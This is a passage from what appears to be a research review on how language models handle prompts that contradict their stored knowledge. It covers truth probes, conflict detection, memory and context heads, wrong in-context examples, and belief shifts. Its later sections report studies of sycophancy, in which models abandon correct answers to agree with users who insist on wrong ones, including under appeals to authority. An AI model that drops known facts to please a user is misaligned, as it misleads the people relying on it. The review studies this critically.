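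An angle of 0° means the passage left the direction unchanged, and 90° means the two directions are orthogonal. A relative magnitude above 1 means the passage pushed the true and false completions further apart. If the vector encodes truth, the angle also predicts how well a probe built without context would separate them. The separation along the old direction is multiplied by cos θ, so it halves at 60° and disappears at 90°. The probe's ranking would reverse only beyond 90°.

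The angle between the truth directions with and without context went through three phases in all four models. It was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply, and then either levelled off or rose again. In Llama and Mistral, it began to fall around layer 9 and was lowest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it stayed close to 90° until layers 14 to 16 and was lowest between layers 20 and 25. Probes in the early layers could hardly tell true from false, so the right angle there does not mean that the passage had changed how the models represented truth. The two directions were most alike in the middle layers, where probes worked best, though the angle never reached zero.

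Most of the passages in this study were ordinary evidence, such as fact-checks and film synopses. ConflictQA instead supplies two passages for each question, one that agrees with a model's memory and one that contradicts it. Adarsh and colleagues turned 1,244 of its questions into statements. The contradicting passages consistently turned the truth vector further than the agreeing ones. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the angle also kept growing through the later layers after a contradicting passage, while for most other datasets it stayed flat.

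The contradicting passages were longer, averaging 82 words against 51, which might account for some of the difference, but a comparison with irrelevant text makes this less likely. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of irrelevant text did, and four of those kinds had the same number of words as the passage they replaced. The difference was 12 to 17 degrees in Mistral and only 2 to 5 in SmolLM. In Qwen, contradicting passages turned the vector further than nonsense did, but no further than real text on another subject. Agreeing passages turned Llama's vector about as much as irrelevant text did, or less.

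The relative magnitudes in the last layer show a different pattern.

| Passage | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts memory | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| Agrees with memory | 1.34 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.16 |

In three of the four models, true and false completions were further apart after a passage that agreed with the model's memory than after one that contradicted it. So contradiction changes the vector's direction more than its length.

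These passages may not have contradicted anything the four models knew, because this study's version of ConflictQA was built around GPT-4's memory. Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may lack the same knowledge. They also had to drop every statement for which a model failed to follow all four instructions. With a contradicting passage in the prompt, Llama followed them only 51% of the time.

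A more basic doubt is whether the vector encodes truth at all. For any one statement, the true and false completions differ only in whether the prompt told the model to support or refute it. If the statement were mislabeled, both of its truth vectors would point the opposite way, but their lengths and the angle between them would be the same. These two measures therefore can't distinguish a vector that encodes truth from one that encodes "support" versus "refute". If the vector encodes the latter, a passage that contradicts memory changes how the model represents the task of arguing for or against a claim, which would be unsurprising.

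The paper also found that linear probes could classify completions as true or false, a result that does depend on the labels. If a dataset has as many true statements as false ones, the instruction alone can't predict the label, so a successful probe must use something else. Another experiment added the average truth vector to the model's activations. With a passage in the prompt, this flipped every tested answer in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, but only 11% of Qwen's when the passage contradicted memory. These flips are not conclusive, because a push from "support" towards "refute" would also turn a yes into a no. A cleaner test would be to fit a probe to plain statements, with no instruction to take sides, and then freeze it.

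### Detecting a conflict and judging it

A model might register that a passage disagrees with its memory without representing either as true. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of this disagreement. They asked Llama 3 8B questions without a passage to find its stored answers, then gave it passages that either agreed with those answers or contradicted them. Their main results use NQ-Swap, a dataset that creates contradictions by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type, such as one person's name with another's.

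Zhao and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at every layer to distinguish passages that contradict the model's memory from passages that agree with it. The probes used the vector at the end of the prompt, before the first word of the answer. Their accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14, and then fell slightly.

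Another set of probes, applied only to cases where the passage contradicted memory, predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. Their predictions improved until layer 16. Between layers 20 and 30, a few large entries dominated the residual stream vector more when the model answered from the passage than when it answered from memory.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model chooses a source after it has detected the conflict. The order of the peaks fits this conclusion, but the peaks are only two layers apart and both curves rise gradually. The researchers also did not remove the conflict signal to see whether the choice changed. A swapped name in NQ-Swap may also fit badly with the rest of its passage, so a probe could learn to detect edited text without comparing the passage with memory.

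Even a perfect conflict detector could not determine whether the context or the model's memory is correct. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example in which the context is correct. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has stored Argentina as the reigning football champions, and a prompt reports that Spain beat Argentina in the final. This report contradicts memory just as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" does, so a conflict probe should flag both. A truth probe would be wrong about the report if it always followed memory, and wrong about Sydney if it always followed context. High accuracy at detecting conflict therefore doesn't show whether the truth probe's output changes when context contradicts memory.

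Conflict probes still have practical uses. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a system that retrieves documents to answer a question and uses a conflict probe to mark statements that contradict the model's memory. The marks are meant to make the model give those statements more weight, so the system treats the context as the better source. Tests of a model's answers can also separate noticing a conflict from choosing a side. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) scores which side a model picks on multiple-choice questions, and separately scores whether its answer or written reasoning mentions the conflict.

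It is also uncertain how far a conflict probe generalises. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on NQ-Swap and applied it to a different task, in which Qwen2.5 7B split biographies of famous people into separate claims. Yen altered a year in each biography and told the model to correct any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. At the last layer, the probe distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98.

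That result is weaker evidence of a shared conflict signal than it looks, because random directions can also separate the two groups well. At the same layer, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. The claims were few and similar in form, so almost any direction may separate the groups in one order or the other. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer beat random directions, and only under two of the three methods that Yen used to draw them. At layer 22 the AUROC was 0.53. Probes fitted directly to the claims reached at least 0.98 on this comparison at every layer, so the groups were easy to separate with or without a general conflict signal. For truth probes too, a high AUROC on a small set of similar prompts means little without a comparison to random directions.

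### Heads that recall and heads that copy

Before anyone traced truth directions through a conflict, researchers looked for the attention heads that promote the two competing answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that stated a false capital once, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the real one. They multiplied each head's output by the output matrix's vectors for "Warsaw" and "London" to get the logit the head adds to each answer. They called the heads that favoured Warsaw *memory heads* and those that favoured London *in-context heads* (*context heads* in later papers).

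One of Pythia 1.4B's 384 heads, a memory head, had a large effect on the model's answers. Multiplying its values by −0.7 made the model give the false capital 88% of the time and the stored one only 4% of the time. Pushing the model back towards the stored answer was harder.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, worked out the order of events in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by disabling parts of the model and watching the answer. Their account has three steps:

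1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information about the country and the city at the positions where those words stand.
2. Attention carries the question to the last position, first the relation ("capital of") and then the country.
3. In the later layers, memory heads retrieve the stored capital from the country's position while context heads copy the false capital from the prompt, and the two answers meet at the last position.

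Blocking attention from the last position to the false city made the stored answer more probable, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable. So the false sentence also helps the model recall the truth, because it mentions the country again.

Jin and colleagues then removed the heads that worked against the answer they wanted. Averaged over eight models, removing context heads raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The first result shows that one false sentence did not erase the stored fact, since the model could still retrieve Warsaw with London in the prompt. None of these experiments measured a truth direction, so they don't show whether the model still represented the stored answer as true.

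A model can give an answer that matches its memory without retrieving it from memory. When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about a country's capital, GPT-2 XL gave the correct capital 97.6% of the time, mostly by copying the city from the true sentence rather than recalling it from the country's name.

The division into two kinds of head has not held up in every model. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) described a similar competition between recall and copying in *Competition of Mechanisms*. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced it in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B but found the heads far less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B.

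Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can support the remembered answer or the one in the context, depending on how the context presents it. They gave Gemma 2B either a single false sentence or a coherent passage that argued for the same false answer, and removed one head at a time. Removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 after the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage, so the head had supported memory in the first case and the context in the second. Of the four heads whose removal most favoured the false answer after a single sentence, two reversed their effect in this way.

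The effects of removing heads were not additive either. After a coherent passage, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten gave only 0.14. Li and colleagues' explanation is that later heads behave differently because removing earlier heads changes the residual stream they receive. Their method avoids the problem by saving the outputs of a few reliable heads in an undisturbed run, then adding scaled copies of them in a second run.

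A head's role therefore depends on the prompt, and "memory head" is best read as describing its effect in one experiment. The same caution applies to other heads named after a task, such as opinion heads, answer retrieval heads and heads that copy false labels. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studied conflicts between two inconsistent facts stored in a model and likewise found no universal heads for resolving them.

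### What decides which answer wins

The prompt's wording can affect the answer more than the choice of model does. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, and added five other kinds of fact, such as who founded a company. Two of the original findings generally held. Larger models gave the stored answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of stored answers. Models also tended to give the stored answer when texts often mention the country, though this tendency was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3 32B.

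Some models appeared to defer to the prompt only because they had no correct answer stored. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters never named a book's correct author, even when the prompt contained no false claim. Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of stored answers by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral.

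By contrast, small changes to the prompt often had very large effects. The table lists some examples. "Claimed answer" means the false answer supplied in the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer format replaced by "Of course, the capital of … is" | Qwen3 14B | Stored answers rise from 0% to 95% |
| 128 tokens about plant cells inserted between claim and question | Pythia 2.8B | Claimed answers rise from 29% to 93% |
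| The same text about plant cells | Ministral 3B Base | Claimed answers fall by 39 points |
| Single sentence replaced by a coherent passage for the same claim | All 31 | Claimed answers rise in every model, by a median of 19 points |
| Claim stated twice | All Pythia sizes | Claimed answers reach 85–97% |
| Claim negated ("is not London") | Pythia 12B | Claimed answers fall by 42 points |

Instructions can have a similar effect. When the prompt asked for corrections, the model restored the original year in 108 of the 170 claims in Yen's biographies that contained a year, compared with 4 of 186 when the prompt asked only for a list of claims.

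A model therefore has no fixed tendency to trust its memory or its context. Qwen3 14B seems to follow the false claim completely in one format and to be almost unaffected by it in another, although the claim and the stored fact are the same in both. This makes studies of internal representations harder to compare. If a truth readout changes in one experiment but not in another, the prompts may have differed enough to change the outputs as well, and the disagreement may have little to do with truth directions.

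Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt, comparing the stored and claimed capitals layer by layer on 500 prompts for each condition. In every family, a clear preference for either capital appeared only in the second half of the network. This agrees with the late heads that Jin and colleagues found. It is also compatible with Zhao and colleagues' probe, which predicted the winning source best at layer 16 of 32, because a trained probe can pick up information that the logit lens misses. But a readout just before the answer mostly tracks the output, so a late swing from Canberra to Sydney would not show whether a probe at the end of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" still scored that sentence as true.

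## Repeated wrong examples

A prompt can repeatedly contradict what a model knows, either by restating a false claim or by giving many worked examples that all follow the same wrong rule. Random errors could only make the toy model less certain, but a model that picks up a consistent wrong rule can predict the next wrong answer.

### Wrong labels and the layers where accuracy diverges

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea of following such errors through a model's layers. It tested eleven models on classification tasks, in which the prompt contains labelled texts, called *demonstrations*, followed by a new text for the model to label. The fourteen datasets covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing. Prompts contained between 0 and 40 demonstrations.

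The researchers used two versions of each prompt, one with correct labels and one with permuted labels. In the permuted version, every positive headline might be marked "neutral", every neutral one "negative" and every negative one "positive". Both versions had the same format, so format cannot explain the difference in their results, although it might explain the drops that Burns and colleagues found.

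The loss of accuracy generally grew with the number of demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were permuted than when they were correct. Random labels reduced its accuracy by 15 points, and a half-and-half mixture of correct and permuted labels reduced it by 12. On tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the label that fitted the wrong rule twice as often after 40 demonstrations as after none, so it was not simply making random errors.

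Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer, at the position just before the answer. Accuracy rose through the early layers whether the labels were correct or not. At what they call the *critical layers*, the two curves separated, and accuracy with wrong labels began to fall. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14, out of 28, on all but two datasets. In Llama 2 7B it happened between layers 13 and 17. The researchers call the late decline *overthinking*, because stopping the computation early gives better answers. (Experiments in which a user states a wrong opinion also find a shift in the late layers.)

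The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy when the researchers removed different parts of the model after layer 16.

| Part removed | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% | 28.1 |
| Late feed-forward blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% | 27.9 |
| Late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 16.9 |
| All late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% | 16.3 |

Removing the late layers raised accuracy by ten points when the labels were wrong and lowered it only slightly when they were correct. Nearly all of the recovery came from removing the attention heads. A 16-point gap between correct and wrong labels remained, so more than half of the original gap was already present at layer 16. The readout therefore split between earlier and later layers, but the wrong labels affected both.

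The effect was also much weaker in the other two models given this test. Removing late layers raised accuracy with wrong labels from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the labels were correct, so some of the late decline may be unrelated to the labels being wrong.

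### Heads that copy the wrong label

To find out which late heads were responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task with three labels, "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". A *false induction head* attends to the labels in earlier demonstrations, prefers labels that follow items of the same class as the new one, and raises the probability of the labels it attends to. If the demonstrations label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the new word is "beet", such a head attends to "sport" after each vegetable and makes "sport" a more likely answer.

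A *prefix-matching score* measures the first two properties together:

PM = S − D / (L − 1)

S is the head's total attention to labels of same-class items, D is its total attention to the other labels, and L is the number of possible labels. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables and 0.2 on the other labels, its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 on each of the three classes' labels scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0.

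In every model, the scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. The researchers picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. Across the fourteen datasets, this narrowed the gap between correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9%, with only a small loss when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. The five heads also had the third property, raising the logit of the wrong label by an average of 6.5 more than that of the correct one. For random sets of heads, this difference averaged about zero.

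These are good causal results, especially because the researchers chose the heads on the toy task and tested them on real tasks. They also suggest that the model has to classify the new item correctly in order to copy the wrong label for it. To attend to the labels after tomato and kale, the head needs information that beet belongs with them.

GPT-J has learned what "positive" means, but it has no memory of whether a particular headline is positive, so these wrong examples don't quite contradict a stored fact. A prompt that labels every good headline "negative" could be read as redefining the words. To check whether the ordinary meanings mattered, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" as the labels for a set of film reviews. Given wrong demonstrations, the middle layers did better than chance with the real words but not with the letters. The middle layers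 were therefore using the usual meanings of the labels, which are a kind of stored knowledge, though not the kind that a truth probe measures.

Models also don't always adopt the wrong rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. Inverted labels never produced a coherent reversed classifier, and the study's override rate was zero. The gap between natural and inverted demonstrations still widened as the number of demonstrations grew. Wrong labels can evidently ruin a model's accuracy without making it reliably apply the reversed rule.

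### Sums that are always one too high

Arithmetic is closer to a stored fact, since any capable model completes "3+3=" correctly without examples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". All six learned to add one to the sum, and did so more often when given more examples. With eight examples, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 did it almost every time. The expected wrong answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

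Ye and colleagues traced the computation in Gemma 2 9B by patching activations between prompts with correct sums and prompts with wrong ones. They propose the following account:

1. Within each example, the model works out the ordinary sum at the "=" sign. At the next position, where the prompt gives a different number, certain heads attend back to the "=" and register the discrepancy.
2. At the last "=", a group of late *function induction heads* attends to those positions and writes "+1" into the residual stream.
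3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

With 16 examples, the model followed the wrong rule 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs from a prompt of correct sums, the model went back to ordinary addition on every problem. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. When the researchers added the function induction heads' outputs to an unrelated prompt, "2=2, 3=", the model's answer shifted from 3 towards 4, so the heads carry something like "+1".

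The same six heads played a similar role in multiple-choice questions where the examples shifted every answer by one letter, from A to B or from B to C. Replacing these heads restored many of the correct letters, though some answers stayed shifted. This task does involve knowledge of the world, and the result suggests that the model still found the right answer before changing it.

That is the clearest evidence so far that a model keeps using a stored answer under an override, but the task almost guarantees this result. A model has to compute the sum before it can give "one more than the sum", and it has to identify the right class before it can give the permuted label. But a model can repeat the false claim that Australia's capital is Sydney without using the fact that it is Canberra, so it may not need the true answer at all.

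### False theories with worked examples

In *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model can calculate the wrong answer without the right one. The paper's benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science. About 200 of the theories come from real pseudoscience on the internet, and the researchers invented the rest in the same style.

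In one prompt, a user claims that every moving object has a "motion force", equal to its mass times its final velocity divided by the time taken. Three worked examples apply the formula. The user then asks for the *actual* average net force on a real 4 kg object whose velocity rises from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

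The main measure is the *Reality Rate*, the share of real answers among responses that match either the real answer or the false theory's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%, four other recent models scored between 37% and 45%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%. A response that matches the false theory isn't necessarily a mistake about physics. The user's theory defines "motion force" as the object's "actual average net force", so a model that answers 24 may have taken the question to use the user's definition.

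The worked examples caused most of the drop in the Reality Rate. Removing them raised the rate for the Qwen3 base models by an average of 29.8 points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5. Removing both raised it by 43.8, to roughly 70%. The models therefore still gave the false theory's answer fairly often when nothing in the prompt was misleading, and for those questions they may have had no correct stored answer to override.

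Larger Qwen3 models were much better at learning from examples but no better at telling when the examples didn't apply. Between the 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Li and colleagues describe this as an inverse trend, but the evidence for one is weak. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions had Reality Rates of 27.7% and 27.5%, so nearly the whole drop occurred in the largest model.

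Training made a bigger difference than model size. Symbol Tuning, which teaches models to rely on examples by replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, cut the 14-billion-parameter model's Reality Rate from 24.1% to 8.3%. Li and colleagues' own method, which mixes in examples whose rule does not apply to the question, raised the rate to 36.9%.

They also looked inside the 4-billion-parameter base model. For each theory, they ran the prompt with and without the worked examples and recorded the activity of single neurons in the feed-forward blocks, at the position just before the first token where the real and false answers differ. They looked for neurons that fairly consistently became more active when the examples were present and pushed the output directly towards the false answer. The strongest candidates were in the last three of the model's 36 layers (33 to 35, counting from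 0).

The search used 486 theories, leaving 209 for a causal test. In that test, the researchers gave the model the full prompt but replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the prompt without examples. The table shows how much the real answer's logit rose relative to the false answer's.

| Neurons replaced | Change towards the real answer | Range for five random sets |
|---|---|---|
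| 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
| 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The changes grow with the number of neurons and are larger than those from every random set, but they are tiny. A change of 0.069 would raise an answer's probability from 50% to about 51.7%. The change for 20 neurons has a standard error of about 0.035, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

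The location of these neurons also depends partly on the method. Li and colleagues searched only layers 24 to 35, because a neuron's direct effect on the output is easier to interpret there, and they acknowledge that earlier layers may be involved too. Neurons near the output could slightly favour 24 over 8 whether or not the model still represents 8 as correct, and the study didn't measure anything that could distinguish these two cases.

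### How the evidence adds up

In most of these experiments, more examples had a larger effect, but the effect need not grow linearly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for this relation. It treats the model's answer as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the model should answer as a certain character would or that it should answer as usual. Each example in the prompt is evidence that it should answer as the character.

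In Bayesian reasoning, independent pieces of evidence add up on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other. If every example counted equally, ten examples would add ten times as much as one. Earlier work had found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues raise the number of examples, N, to a power below 1:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

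probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Here b is the log odds before any examples, which is negative for behaviour the model normally avoids, γ is the weight of the first example, and α sets how fast later ones lose weight. The last term is for *activation steering*, in which the experimenter adds a fixed direction, multiplied by a strength m, to the model's activations. This term is zero without steering.

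For example, if b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 (values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), the log odds are −4 + √N.

| Examples, N | Log odds | Probability of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 9 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 16 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 25 | +1 | 73.1% |
| 36 | +2 | 88.1% |
| 64 | +4 | 98.2% |

The probability follows a sigmoid when plotted against √N, a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The evidence accumulates smoothly, and ever more slowly as N grows, but the behaviour seems to change rather suddenly because the probability hardly moves until the log odds approach zero.

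The two hypotheses are equally probable at the crossover point, N* = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 4² = 16 examples in this case. If the model's initial resistance were twice as strong, with b = −8, the crossover would come at 64 examples, four times as many. Steering that added 1 to the log odds would lower the original crossover from 16 to 9.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from five characters, such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's average probabilities at r = 0.98 on held-out data. They found similar results for a sentiment task with permuted labels, close to the one Halawi and colleagues used.

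The correlation is impressive, but the data left out of the fit were for other strengths of steering, so it does not show whether a curve fitted to a few examples predicts what happens after many. The formula also fits averages better than individual answers. Bigelow and colleagues equate the model's "belief" with the probability of the answer. They intervened inside the model only by steering, and did not measure its internal representation of truth.

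Even so, the formula is a reason to be careful when comparing experiments. If a truth readout followed a curve like this one, a researcher who used 4 examples would report that it stayed, and one who used 36 would report that it moved, even though the model and mechanism were the same. The number that counts as "many" would also depend on the material. For the Pythia models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, stating a false capital twice was usually enough.

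One experiment tracked internal representations as the context grew, but it studied the roles of words rather than truth. *ICLR* (2025) assigned familiar words new positions in an invented network and filled the prompt with random walks through it. As the walks got longer, the model's representations suddenly reorganised to match the network. When the words already had a strong order, such as the days of the week, the new structure appeared but did not replace the old one. A truth readout might behave either way, depending on how firmly the model learned the fact in training.

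### Repeated claims and long contexts

Most studies that repeat claims, rather than examples of a rule, have measured only outputs. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information about fictional people, buildings and events. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media users, but repetition alone could reverse this preference when the less credible source's claim was repeated. The models seem to treat a second copy of a claim as further evidence, even though it contains no new information. Because the people, buildings and events were invented, the models had no stored facts about them for the repetition to overcome.

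People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested for this effect in four models that played social media users. Each model was shown five feeds of four posts each, with one claim appearing in every feed. It then rated that claim and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth and, in separate runs, for importance, interest and sentiment.

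| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, as expected from the illusory truth effect. It raised all of Qwen's ratings, importance most of all, so Qwen's higher truth ratings may reflect general familiarity. Gemma's truth ratings rose most for claims it had initially rated as false. Bouleimen and colleagues' fitted line for the higher of two randomness settings shows a gain of about 1.6 points for a claim that scored 2 when new, and about 0.1 for one that scored 6.

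This design compares five exposures with none, so it can't show whether a single exposure would have had as large an effect. The surrounding posts also explained about as much of the variation in ratings as the claims themselves did. Bouleimen and colleagues recorded only the ratings, so they can't tell whether a higher rating for a familiar claim came from a change in the model's truth signal or in how the model turns that signal into a number.

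Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of context in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts. In conversations of two to ten rounds, stated positions shifted early, while the models' choices of action kept changing for longer. When models read 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, the shift generally kept growing for conservative books but came early or not at all for progressive ones.

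Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each political topic and found no consistent reduction in the opinion shift, so the most relevant content was not clearly responsible for it. Simply counting repeated claims is therefore a poor way to measure what a long context does. But these were opinions, with no correct answer in the weights, and the researchers explicitly left internal representations to future work. A change of opinion over ten rounds is not evidence that a truth direction has moved, even though other experiments have found conversations that reverse readouts along such directions.

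For facts, the closest test of accumulating pressure is *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026). They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then contradicted it over up to four turns, with growing insistence and finally an appeal to authority. Models adopted the false answer in 51.7% to 95.9% of cases, depending on the model. Because the turns also differed in the kind of pressure they applied, these rates reveal little about the effect of repetition alone. In a separate comparison, Qwen 3.5 4B's rate of false answers was 27.3 percentage points higher when the cues were spread over several turns than when they were given together at the end.

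Most of the correct answers came back when the researchers asked again in a new conversation, as expected, since the weights had not changed. (Further training on repeated false statements does change the weights, and *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that it can replace a model's internal factual preferences.) Within the same conversation, Llama 3.2 3B gave the correct answer in only 8% of cases after adopting the false one, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model returned to it every time. Dutta and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and they note that identifying an internal representation of the fact would take separate evidence. But the DeepSeek model's answers show that a model can adopt a false claim in one turn and still retrieve the stored fact in the next, with the whole argument in its context.

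## A user who insists on a wrong answer

A false claim can also come from the user. For example, a user writes "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I correct?", and a model that would otherwise answer Canberra replies "Yes". This is both an override and a case of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them. Sycophancy is not an override if it contradicts no stored fact, as when a model praises a bad poem or agrees with a false claim about something it never learned.

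Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when it gives in. The user's opinion may stop the model from arriving at the right answer, so that nothing inside it marks Sydney as wrong. Or the model may mark Sydney as wrong, as it would any false statement, and agree anyway.

### The right answer never takes the lead

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Before each question, a user said something like "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The user's claim changed a correct answer less often than these rates suggest, because they include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, and a model that guessed at random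 would agree with the user 25% of the time.

Users who introduced themselves as experts got about as much agreement as beginners did, with a gap of at most 4.4% in any model. Models agreed 13.6% less on average when the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe"). But authority matters in some settings. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B gave up 38% of its correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one, and 84% when the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor". Llama 3.1 8B gave up about half in both cases.

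To see when the user's answer takes over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and turned the logits of the four options into a *decision score*:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here l_x is the logit of option x, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four. If A, B, C and D have logits of 2, 5, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in layers 1 to 10. The scores with and without the user's opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19. The right answer pulled ahead when the prompt contained no opinion, but when it contained one, the user's answer pulled ahead and became dominant at around layer 19. Wang and colleagues write that with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". This differs from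 the overthinking that Halawi and colleagues found, in which accuracy rose and then fell.

On this evidence, the model never forms a finished answer for the user's opinion to overturn. But the decision score misses whatever the logit lens misses. It also sets the leading option to 1 however small its lead, so it gives little information about how strongly the model prefers that option.

Wang and colleagues also swapped vectors between runs. Putting the vector from the run without the opinion into the run with it lowered Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. They made these swaps at layer 32, after which only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain. Replacing the vector there is almost the same as replacing the answer, so the swap would work wherever in the network the opinion first had its effect.

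### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that the user's opinion takes effect several layers before the logit lens shows anything. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on MMLU questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, even with the options rearranged, and on which a wrong opinion changed its answer, so every case they analysed is an override. Llama changed its answer in response to at least one wrong opinion on 32.8% of the questions it knew.

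They compared three runs of each question:

- In the *plain* run, the model sees only the question and answers "D", helium.
- In the *deceptive* run, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model answers "B", hydrogen.
- In the *label-swapped* run, the user gives no opinion, but helium and hydrogen have exchanged letters. The model answers "B", which is now correct.

The deceptive and label-swapped runs both change the answer from D to B, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. Effects that appear only in the deceptive run are therefore probably due to the opinion, while effects that appear in both come from the ordinary process of choosing a letter.

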